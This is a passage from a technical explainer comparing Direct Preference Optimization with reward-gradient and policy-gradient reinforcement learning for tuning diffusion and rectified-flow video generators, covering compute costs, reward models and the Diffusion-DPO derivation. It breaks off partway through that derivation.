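# Direct Preference Optimization for diffusion and rectified-flow video models, and whether reward-based reinforcement learning is impractical for video

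## How video generators work and what it means to tune them to preferences

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of captioned videos, then adjust it so that people like its clips better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models, does this using pairs of clips in which someone has marked the better one. Other methods use a reward model, a network that scores a clip roughly as a human judge would. Some of them use the gradient of that score to adjust the generator directly. Others have the generator produce clips, score them, and train it to make clips like the high-scoring ones more likely.

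Around 2024 and early 2025, many developers considered both alternatives to DPO impractical for video, and chose DPO. By November 2026, *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan group, described reinforcement learning as a standard post-training method for diffusion models, the family that includes most open video generators. Whether the earlier judgement was right, and whether it still holds, depends on how a generator makes a clip and what each tuning method has to compute.

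### Predicting noise and predicting velocity

A diffusion model learns to undo noise that its trainers add on purpose. Write $x_0$ for a clean sample and let the noise level $t$ run from 0 (clean data) to 1 (pure noise). A training step, in the form that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, established, begins with a clean sample, a random noise level and a block of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape as the sample. The trainer mixes them,

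$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $\sigma_t$ rises from 0 towards 1. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ (and, in a text-to-video model, the prompt) and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2,$$

with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights.

This loss simplifies a longer one that Ho and his co-authors derived from a bound on the likelihood of the data, which gives each noise level its own weight. Dropping the weights produced better images but slightly worse likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, the distance between generated and real images (FID, where lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The simplified loss is therefore only a loose measure of how probable a sample is, and any tuning method that uses it to estimate that probability will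 be imprecise too.

Because $x_t$ is known, an estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean sample, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. Minimising the error in the noise therefore also minimises the error in the clean sample, as *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) explains.

Many recent video generators use rectified flow instead, which replaces the curved mixing schedule with a straight line. In the notation of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, $x_1$ is a block of pure noise and

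$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0.$$

The velocity $v$ is the direction from the clean data to the noise, and it is constant along the line. The network learns to predict it by minimising $\mathbb{E}\,\|v - v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. For example, if the video were a single number, $x_0 = 2$, and the noise were $x_1 = -1$, the velocity would be $-3$, and a quarter of the way along the line $x_t$ would be $1.25$. Subtracting $t\,v$ from $x_t$ recovers the clean value, $1.25 + 0.75 = 2$. Adding $(1-t)\,v$ to $x_t$ gives the noise, so a model that predicts velocity also predicts noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two kinds of model as descriptions of the same velocity field, which carries noise to data.

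(Notation varies. The technical report *Wan* (2025), on Alibaba's open video generator of that name, puts noise at 0 and data at 1, which flips the sign of the velocity.)

Getting from noise to a clip takes more than one step, even though the training lines are straight, because the lines for many combinations of clean video and noise pass through the same $x_t$. A squared-error loss pushes the network's prediction towards the average of their velocities. At pure noise, that average points to a blur of all the clips that would fit the prompt. A small step in that direction narrows the possibilities, so the next prediction is more specific and the path bends.

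### Sampling, step by step

Generation therefore starts from random noise at $t = 1$ and works down to $t = 0$ in small moves. To get from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the simplest sampler, Euler's method, computes

$$x_s = x_t - (t - s)\,v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

and repeats. Each move needs a fresh call to the network, and the calls cannot run side by side in this scheme, since each starts from the result of the one before.

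Ho and his co-authors used 1,000 network calls per image. Better solvers have since greatly reduced that number. The Wan report gives around 50 steps for its own sampler, and Lin and colleagues give 32 or 64 as typical for current models. Most generators use classifier-free guidance, which calls the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Lai and his co-authors therefore measure compute in network calls rather than steps. *HorizonFlow* (2026), for example, describes a 35-step video generator that needs 70 network calls per clip. Distilled models learn to reproduce a slower model's output in three or four large steps.

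Samplers also differ in whether they add randomness during sampling. The original diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Euler's method adds none, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same clip. This is convenient for users, but it makes some kinds of reinforcement learning harder to apply, because they need each step to have a probability that training can raise or lower.

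### One clip in numbers

The sampler works on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, rather than on pixels. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has learned to compress video into this much smaller block of numbers and to rebuild the video from it. All noising and denoising happens in the latent, and the VAE decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

An 81-frame clip from Wan2.1 at 480 × 832 pixels lasts about five seconds at 16 frames per second. Wan's VAE shrinks height and width eightfold. It encodes the first frame by itself and compresses each group of four later frames into one latent frame, as *Latent Bridge* (2026) explains, which makes 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames. Each latent position holds 16 channels, so the latent is a block of 21 × 16 × 60 × 104, or about 2.1 million numbers, roughly 46 times fewer than the 97 million or so in the colour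 frames.

This is still a lot of data for one network call. Wan's transformer cuts each latent frame into patches of 2 × 2, which gives 1,560 tokens per frame (a figure also in *VideoMLA* (2026)) and 32,760 for the clip. Each attention layer relates every token to every other, which makes more than a billion pairs, and the small 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan has 30 of these layers. The experiments in *FastVMT* (2026) use this clip size with 50 denoising steps. With guidance, 50 steps require 100 passes through the network, and the decoder must then run before a person or a machine can watch the result.

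The decoding stage matters for tuning because most reward models take frames as input, so a clip must be decoded before it can be scored. A method that uses the gradient of the score with respect to the latent must also differentiate through the decoder, unless the reward model reads latents directly.

### From preferences to scores

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate web video, which is not what most users want to see. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that pretrained generators reproduce the average web clip, which is often blurred or static, and that they tend towards very small movements because less motion leaves less room for visible errors. Asking people which of two clips moves better is easier than writing a formula for "good motion".

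Such data is made up of preference pairs, each containing two samples for the same prompt, one marked as better (the winner) and one as worse (the loser). To build their dataset, Liu and colleagues wrote and collected 16,000 prompts, ran them through 12 video generators, and had professional annotators compare the results in 182,000 pairs. The annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and fit with the prompt separately, and could declare a tie. A clip can have better motion than another but fit the prompt less well, so which video is better often depends on how a developer weighs the three criteria.

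A reward model turns these comparisons into a score $r(x_0, y)$ for a clip $x_0$ and a prompt $y$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal for the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one clip beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x_0^w \text{ beats } x_0^l) = \sigma\big(r(x_0^w, y) - r(x_0^l, y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

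Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. To train the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x_0^w, y) - r(x_0^l, y))$ over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Adding ten points to every clip's score for a prompt would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

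The model is convenient but somewhat crude. It puts all clips for a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its plain form also doesn't allow ties. Liu and his co-authors used an extension with a parameter that sets how common ties are; at their setting, two clips with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time. They used this extension to train VideoReward, a reward model that scores the three qualities separately.

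A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on, and training a generator to raise its score will exploit the mismatches. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Liu and his co-authors warn that this can happen with their own model, VideoReward, whose scores can stay high while human judges see a marked fall in video quality. Such mismatches might come from how reward models process video. VideoReward samples two frames per second, so it receives a five-second clip as about ten still frames, and a flicker that falls between them doesn't affect the score. A model that scores frames one at a time doesn't penalize a video in which nothing moves.

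### The common objective

The usual defence is to reward the generator for high scores and penalise it for straying from where it started. In this setting the generator is called the policy, written $p_\theta$, because what matters is the probability with which it produces each sample. A frozen copy from before tuning serves as the reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid y)}\big[r(x_0, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)\big),$$

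with the second term averaged over prompts as well. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over clips from the policy, of $\log\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid y)/p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid y)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on clips that the reference model would rarely make. Suppose tuning makes a certain clip ten times as likely as before. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that clip contributes a penalty of 0.23 points of reward. A small $\beta$ lets the policy chase the score, and a large one holds it close to the reference model, faults included. Nothing in the formula detects reward hacking. The penalty only limits how far the policy can go in search of it.

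This objective is straightforward to work with for a language model, since the network outputs a probability for each token and the probability of a whole answer is their product. A diffusion or rectified-flow model outputs noise or velocity, not the probability of a finished video, and computing that probability exactly would take a great deal of computation. Methods from language models therefore need a substitute for this probability or a way to avoid using it.

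There are three ways to optimize this objective. DPO trains directly on preference pairs, making the winner more likely relative to the loser and measuring both against the reference model. Reward-gradient methods differentiate the score with respect to the sample, which gives the direction in which to change the clip, and pass this gradient back into the generator. Policy-gradient methods make high-scoring samples more likely and need only the score, not its gradient. One such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several clips for the same prompt.

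DPO sometimes uses a reward model. In their DPO experiments, Liu and his co-authors had VideoReward choose the preferred videos to simulate human feedback. In this setup, the reward model scores videos only before training starts.

### What gets trained, and on whose videos

Developers often tune only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 32, the rank Lin and colleagues use on Wan2.1, trains 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million. This saves the memory that gradients and optimiser records would need for the full matrix, and switching off the added weights restores the reference model. LoRA saves much less of the memory used to store intermediate results for the backward pass, which for long videos can take more memory than the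 weights.

The other choice is where the training videos come from. Off-policy training uses samples from an older or different model, such as a fixed set of pairs that annotators judged months ago. On-policy training uses samples from the current model. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between relevance and ease of collection. Old pairs are easy to reuse, but they may correct faults that the current model does not have and miss the ones it does. Fresh samples show its current faults, including new ones that tuning has introduced, but using them requires generating new videos.

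Each complete generation made for scoring is a rollout. In practice, rollouts come from slightly older weights than the ones being trained. A frozen "old policy" generates a batch of rollouts, the current policy trains on it, and the old policy is then updated before the next batch. For video, Lin et al. generate 2,048 rollouts per iteration on 32 GPUs. Their distilled Wan2.1 makes a clip in four network calls, so each iteration takes 8,192 calls to generate its rollouts. With an ordinary 50-step sampler and guidance, it would take 204,800 calls.

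## Why reward-based reinforcement learning was judged impractical for video

Reward-based training for video was judged impractical because rollouts require a lot of compute and because developers often had no way to compute the reward's gradient. These obstacles block different methods, so it matters which one someone had in mind when calling reinforcement learning impractical.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

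A developer who called a video reward "non-differentiable" could have meant that the reward had no gradient, that the software discarded the gradient, or that computing it took more memory than the GPUs had.

Human preferences don't provide a gradient. Someone who prefers one clip to another can't say how that preference would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. Text-recognition accuracy, a reward for teaching image generators to spell, has the same problem. A program reads the lettering in the image and measures how much of it matches the requested text. Most tiny changes to the image don't affect the score, and a few make it jump, so it has no useful gradient. When Lin and colleagues trained an image generator on this reward in 2026, they had to leave out both of their reward-gradient methods.

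VideoReward, which later papers usually call VideoAlign, is a neural network that Liu and colleagues describe as differentiable, a property they blame for making it easy to exploit. But its scoring software takes the path of a video file and decodes the file itself, so gradients cannot pass from the frames back to the latent that produced them. Lin and colleagues tuned Wan2.1 on a sum of four rewards, two from VideoAlign and two from HPSv3, a model that scores single frames. Their reward-gradient methods could use gradients only from the HPSv3 rewards. This hardly mattered in their experiment, because HPSv3 accounted for 96% of the total reward, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who mainly wanted better motion. The obstacle is in the software, and someone could remove it by rewriting the scorer to accept frames directly from memory.

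Memory is a harder limit. Differentiating a network requires storing the intermediate results of every layer or recomputing them. For a video reward, the chain of layers runs from the score back through the reward model and the VAE decoder to the latent. In *DOLLAR*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured the memory used by one part of this chain while training a fast generator of ten-second clips. Their reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, score one image at a time and have about 630 million parameters each. Scoring all 128 frames of a clip took about 6 GB, but differentiating the score took more than 90 GB, which exceeds the 80 GB capacity of the A100 GPU they used. The 90 GB figure is for small frames of 192 × 320 pixels and excludes the decoder and the generator.

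Using fewer frames reduces memory use. The same measurement was 12.4 GB for 12 frames and 48.4 GB for 64, or roughly 0.7 GB per extra frame. Ding and colleagues thought even the reduced amount could be too much on top of training a video model. A gradient from 12 frames also carries no information about the other 116.

Liu and colleagues also wrote that computing the gradient in pixel space means backpropagating through the full VAE decoder, which takes a lot of computing resources. They were discussing how to steer a video during generation rather than how to train the generator, but the gradient is the same. Both groups' solution was a small reward model that takes latents as input. The ones in *DOLLAR* had fewer than 800,000 parameters, and differentiating them took under 30 MB of memory. Because such a model is trained to imitate another reward's scores, it can also supply an approximate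 gradient for a reward that is not differentiable.

By the end of 2024, a partial workaround for all three problems already existed. By 2026, reward-gradient methods could work within the memory limit, but they needed extra hardware and shortcuts. Lin and colleagues ran theirs on 48 GPUs instead of 32, decoded one latent frame at a time, and computed the gradient from 21 of the 81 frames.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

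Policy gradients do not require the derivative of the reward. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents reinforcement learning as a framework for objectives that cannot be differentiated. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO) and DPOK brought reinforcement learning to image diffusion models in 2023.

Both treat generation as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model takes a noisy sample, a noise level and a prompt, and chooses a slightly cleaner sample. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) explains that the reward in DDPO depends only on the final sample, so the earlier steps receive no reward of their own.

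Let the sampler visit noise levels $1 = t_N > t_{N-1} > \dots > t_0 = 0$. With the original diffusion sampler, every move is a draw from a Gaussian:

$$p_\theta(x_{t_{k-1}} \mid x_{t_k}, y) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_{t_k}, t_k, y),\; \eta_k^2 I\big).$$

The network sets the mean $\mu_\theta$ and the sampler sets the spread $\eta_k$. The log-probability of a move is then easy to compute:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t_{k-1}} \mid x_{t_k}, y) = -\frac{\|x_{t_{k-1}} - \mu_\theta(x_{t_k}, t_k, y)\|^2}{2\eta_k^2} + \text{constant}.$$

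This gets around the difficulty that a diffusion model doesn't output the probability of a finished video. DDPO uses the probability of the path that led to the video. Call that path $\tau$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves and of the starting noise, and the starting noise doesn't depend on the weights. Using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the expected reward is

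$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[r(x_0, y)\big] = \int r(x_0, y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, r(x_0, y) \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t_{k-1}} \mid x_{t_k}, y) \Big].$$

Here the reward is only a number that multiplies the rest, so it could come from a person, a program that reads files, or a network too large to differentiate.

For example, suppose the sample is a single number, the network outputs a mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.60. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(0.60 - 0.50)/0.10^2 = 10$. The update therefore moves the mean up towards 0.60 if the final clip gets a positive reward, and down if the reward is negative.

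The formula gives all 50 steps of a chain the same multiplier, whether they helped or not. If a clip scores well because of a decision at the third step but has a clumsy ending, the update reinforces both. Separating the helpful decisions from the rest requires averaging over many rollouts. A reward-gradient method, by contrast, gets a direction for every number in the latent from a single clip.

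### What happened when researchers tried it on video

Ding and colleagues used DDPO as a baseline in *DOLLAR*. Their generator was a distilled model with only four sampling steps, trained on eight GPUs with one clip per GPU. Even so, they had enough memory to compute log-probabilities for at most two steps, so they trained only the last two. They did not run ReFL (which differentiates the score of a one-step guess at the clean sample) or DRaFT (which differentiates through the last few sampling steps), because both exceeded the memory of a single GPU.

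These limits are real, but the one on DDPO came from Ding and colleagues' procedure rather than from the method itself. They computed the log-probabilities while sampling and then made one backward pass over their sum, so they had to keep the intermediate results of all the trained steps in memory at once. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a developer can instead save the latents during sampling and process them later, one step at a time. This takes extra network calls but no more memory than training on one step. The few-step GRPO of Lin and colleagues replays stored steps in this way.

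Storing a full denoising trajectory takes little memory if the developer keeps only the latents. For the five-second Wan2.1 clip, one latent takes about 4.2 MB at two bytes per number, so all 51 latents of a 50-step chain take about 0.2 GB. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *SHIFT* that storing full trajectories takes a prohibitive amount of memory, but that is true only if the developer also keeps the network's intermediate activations.

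The DDPO baseline, a policy gradient method, trained only half the steps but nearly matched the latent reward model, which could follow the gradient. With PickScore as the reward, both reached the same average score, 0.207, and DDPO was slightly ahead on VBench, a benchmark for video generators (81.84 against 81.71). With HPSv2, the latent reward model was ahead on both measures, and people preferred its videos in 57.3% of comparisons, excluding ties. The test used a four-step model at low resolution, so it doesn't show that DDPO would have worked on a full-size generator. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy gradients were unworkable for video.

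### Instability and the need for randomness

DDPO and DPOK also had a reputation for instability. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that both became unstable with more than about 100 prompts. A text-to-video model must handle whatever its users type, so a method limited to 100 prompts is of little use. According to Xue and colleagues, this instability is why production models mostly relied on DPO and ReFL.

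They had a competing method to promote, but their own experiments support part of the complaint. When they used DDPO's objective to train a rectified-flow model, training diverged every time. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older image model, DDPO raised the image reward score from 0.239 to 0.297, while a version of DPO that generated its own fresh pairs raised it only to 0.241. DDPO's trouble therefore depended on the model and the scale.

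A model's reward score can rise even as its outputs become less varied. Barceló and colleagues used DDPO to tune a model of celebrity faces and compared 1,000 images from before and after tuning. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the tuned model's faces looked alike, clustered around the original model's highest-scoring image.

Rectified flow added a further problem. Euler's method adds no noise, so its moves have no probabilities to raise or lower. Using a tiny amount of noise doesn't help, because the derivative grows as the noise shrinks. In the one-number example, a typical draw lands one spread away from the mean, which gives a derivative of about $1/\eta$. That is 10 for a spread of 0.1 and 1,000 for a spread of 0.001. At zero there is no density to differentiate. Most of the newer video generators used rectified flow, so DDPO couldn't be applied to them unmodified.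 Xue and colleagues made it applicable by adding noise to the sampler, but DDPO still diverged in their experiments.

For models that depend on classifier-free guidance, Xue and colleagues found that they had to train the outputs with and without the prompt together, which doubled memory use. They also made fewer updates per batch to keep training stable.

One might hope to save money by reusing old rollouts. DDPO has a version that does this. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, which corrects for the difference between the current model and the older one that made the video. This works while the two models are close, but "close" is a demanding condition for video. Suppose a few updates shift the mean of one denoising step by 1% of the noise's spread in every entry of the latent. For a latent with $D$ entries, the median of the ratio is then

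$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, D \times 0.01^2\big).$$

The latent of a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 entries, which gives about 0.44. The Wan2.1 clip has about 2.1 million, which gives $e^{-105}$, or zero for any practical purpose. (Lin and colleagues soften this by averaging the squared differences over the latent instead of adding them up. The result is no longer a true probability ratio, but it stays near 1.)

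Ye and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for high-resolution video, because frequently generating fresh rollouts takes too much compute and training on stale ones is unstable. They made this argument in 2026, after most people had stopped accepting it.

### Counting network calls

The expense of fresh rollouts is easy to illustrate. Suppose a policy-gradient method generates 16 clips for one prompt, with 50 sampling steps per clip and two network calls per step because of guidance. That is

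$$16 \times 50 \times 2 = 1{,}600$$

forward passes before the model has learned anything. The developer then has to decode and score 16 clips and train on them.

A DPO update on a stored pair adds noise to the winner and the loser and runs both through the policy and the reference model. This takes four forward passes, two through each model, plus a backward pass through the policy. The update requires no sampling, decoding or scoring. By this count, DPO needs 400 times less compute per update.

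The gap is even wider for long videos. Some generators produce a video block by block, running the whole denoising process for each block. In an undated project note, Li, Tan and colleagues say that every rollout from such a model takes a prohibitive amount of computation, since the model is called once for each denoising step in every block. They propose starting with short rollouts and extending only a random selection of them.

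The factor of 400 excludes the network calls used to generate the videos in the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues used 108,000 videos to make their 182,000 pairs. Several of the generators were commercial, so outsiders cannot count the calls. If each video took 100 calls, the total would be 10.8 million, enough for 6,750 of the 16-clip batches above. That is about 59 calls per pair, which raises an update from four calls to about 63 on the first pass through the data. Later passes reuse the same videos, so each update again takes four calls.

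Labelling each pair on three criteria took more than half a million human judgements. This is expensive, but it distinguishes DPO from the alternatives less clearly than the compute needed for generation does, because a developer who trains a reward model on the judgements, as Liu and colleagues did, could also use that model for reinforcement learning.

The saving also disappears if the current model has to generate a new pair for each update. Generating two clips takes 200 calls, so a DPO update on them takes 204. Eight such updates use 16 clips and 1,632 calls, almost the same as the policy-gradient example. Nearly all of DPO's advantage in this count comes from reusing old videos rather than from its loss.

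The two kinds of update also don't teach the model the same amount. The DPO update compares two clips at a single, randomly chosen noise level. The 16 rollouts contain 800 denoising steps that the policy gradient can learn from, and 120 possible pairs of clips. That may not make up for a factor of 400, but a developer can't determine from the call count alone which method will reach a given quality first.

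The example's 1,600 calls per prompt is also on the high side. Xue and colleagues generated 12 clips per prompt with HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video model, using 25 steps and no guidance. That takes 300 calls, less than a fifth as many. They used 32 prompts per iteration, or 9,600 calls, and 64 GPUs. This is a lot of computing, but a company that can pretrain a video generator can afford it.

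### Why the argument needs both obstacles

A non-differentiable reward rules out ReFL, DRaFT and other reward-gradient methods, but it doesn't rule out all reinforcement learning, so it isn't enough reason to choose DPO. DDPO was built for rewards without a gradient. In the table where Xue and colleagues compare methods, only ReFL needs a differentiable reward, while DDPO, DPOK and DPO do not.

The compute that rollouts require is also a weak argument on its own. If the gradient is available, a developer can follow it, which extracts more from each video and so requires fewer videos. ReFL can also avoid sampling all the way to a clean video, because it scores a one-step guess of that video. According to Xue and colleagues, ReFL was one of the two methods that production models relied on.

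A developer is left with DPO only if both obstacles hold: the reward has no gradient the developer can use, and full rollouts take too much compute. Finding a way to compute either the gradient or the rollouts with less compute would therefore be enough to reject the conclusion.

Both obstacles clearly hold for one kind of reward, direct human judgment. It has no gradient, and a policy gradient would need someone to watch every rollout, which is nearly three hours of footage per iteration at the scale Lin and colleagues use. DPO can learn from choices that annotators made once, months earlier. This argument for DPO no longer applies when a reward model replaces the annotators, as it did in the Flow-DPO experiments.

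Even the combination leaves every method that learns from stored videos with labels or scores, and DPO is only one of these. Liu and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on the winners and reward-weighted regression, which trains on all the videos but gives more weight to those with high scores. They preferred DPO because it did better than both. They did not compare it with a policy gradient, and listed PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm for language models at the time, as future work. Their results therefore support DPO over those two methods, but don't show whether reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts would have beaten it.

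Ye and colleagues call fresh rollouts prohibitive for high-resolution video, but *SHIFT* also generates a new batch of videos from the current model in every iteration. It reuses each batch for several updates. It also replaces the path probabilities with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, weighted by reward, which removes the need for a random sampler and stored trajectories.

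## How Diffusion-DPO turns preference pairs into a classification loss

Like *SHIFT*, Diffusion-DPO trains on noise-prediction errors rather than path probabilities, but it doesn't need a score or newly generated clips. It rewrites the KL-regularised objective as a loss on stored preference pairs. The first half of the derivation comes from DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models using an upper bound and an approximation.

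### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose a developer knows the reward and considers a single prompt $y$. The objective is the average reward of the policy's clips minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both terms are averages over the policy's clips, so they fit under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r(x_0,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x_0\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid y)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x_0\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid y)\,e^{r(x_0,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

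The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability for a clip, multiplied by a factor that grows with the clip's reward. These products don't add up to one over all clips. Dividing them by their total, $Z(y)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$p^*(x_0\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid y)\,e^{r(x_0,y)/\beta}}{Z(y)},\qquad Z(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x_0,y)/\beta}\big].$$

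In terms of $p^*$, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p^*(\cdot\mid y)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second reaches its best value, zero, only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimal policy.

For example, suppose the reference model makes a static clip with reward 0 90% of the time and a moving clip with reward 1 the other 10%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the products are 0.9 and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$. Their total is 1.64, so the best policy makes the moving clip 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes the moving clip more than 99.9% of the time. A clip that the reference model never makes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

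### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

A policy-gradient method approaches $p^*$ by generating clips and scoring them. DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x_0,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid y)}+\beta\log Z(y).$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the moving clip became 4.5 times as likely, so the first term is $0.5 \times \log 4.5 \approx 0.75$. The second term is $0.5 \times \log 1.64 \approx 0.25$. They add up to the reward of 1.

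Lai and colleagues explain that the same formula assigns a reward to any policy. Substituting a policy for $p^*$ gives a reward under which that policy would be optimal, which they call its implicit reward. A developer can therefore use the generator's implicit reward as the reward model, so that fitting the reward model to human choices tunes the generator in the same step.

The constant $\beta \log Z(y)$ looks like an obstacle, because computing it requires an average over every clip that the reference model could make for the prompt. But it is the same for all clips with the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's removes the constant. This leaves the DPO loss:

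$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^w\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w\mid y)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^l\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l\mid y)}\right)\right].$$

This is the logistic loss for training an ordinary reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the model's score. Training with it requires no rollouts and no separate reward model.

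The derivation so far is exact, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, both clips are for the same prompt, and the reference model gives both nonzero probability. The policy must also be flexible enough to represent $p^*$, which a real network can only approximate. The pairs needn't come from the reference model, but Lai and colleagues recommend collecting them from models close to the intended policy because that makes the learned reward more reliable where the policy will use it.

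### Why a finished clip has no usable probability

The DPO loss requires $p_\theta(x_0 \mid y)$, the probability that the policy produces one particular finished clip. With a random sampler, a diffusion model could reach the same clip along many different denoising paths, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid y)=\int p_\theta(x_{t_N},\dots,x_{t_1},x_0\mid y)\;dx_{t_1}\cdots dx_{t_N}.$$

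For the five-second Wan2.1 clip with 50 sampling steps, this integral runs over 50 noisy latents of 2.1 million numbers each, or about 105 million dimensions.

A deterministic sampler avoids the integral because each clip has only one path. The developer must instead track how much the velocity field stretches or squeezes space along the whole path. Lai and colleagues call this computationally intensive and warn that gradients through the full trajectory can vanish or explode.

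DDPO avoids the problem by using single denoising steps, whose log-probabilities are exact. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for video, also notes this. But DDPO has to save the noisy states while it generates a clip, and a stored preference pair contains only the two finished clips, without the states that led to them. If another company's generator made the clips, the current policy never went through a series of states that produced them.

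### From clips to denoising paths

Diffusion-DPO first assigns rewards to denoising paths instead of clips. Let $\tau$ again be a complete denoising path from pure noise to a clip, and let $R(\tau, y)$ be its reward. A clip's reward is then the average of $R$ over the paths that could have produced it. In the simplest case, $R$ depends only on the final clip, so this average equals the clip's original reward.

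Diffusion-DPO also changes the penalty, replacing the KL divergence between the two models' clips with the divergence between their paths. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, point out that the path divergence is an upper bound on the clip divergence. It equals the clip divergence plus a non-negative term that measures how differently the two models would arrive at the same clip. The new objective therefore penalises the policy at least as much as the old one, so its value is a lower bound on the old objective's value.

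If the reward depends only on the final clip, this change leaves the best distribution over clips the same. The best distribution over paths is $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid y)\,e^{r(x_0,y)/\beta}/Z(y)$, and summing the probabilities of the paths that end in each clip gives the same $p^*$ as before. The two objectives can still lead to different policies when the network can't represent the best distribution.

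The rest of the DPO argument then carries over with paths in place of clips. Because the pair has no recorded paths, the loss has to average over the possible ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau^w,\tau^l}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^w\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w\mid y)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^l\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l\mid y)}\right]\right)\right].$$

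The inner average is over paths of the current policy that end exactly in the stored winner and the stored loser. An ordinary sampler can't draw such paths, because it starts from noise and has no control over which clip it ends with. Lai and colleagues add that the distribution of these paths changes with the policy's weights, so the gradient would also have to account for this change.

### From paths to single steps

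As in DDPO, the log-probability of a path is a sum over its $N$ steps. The starting noise drops out because both models draw it from the same Gaussian. For step $k$, write

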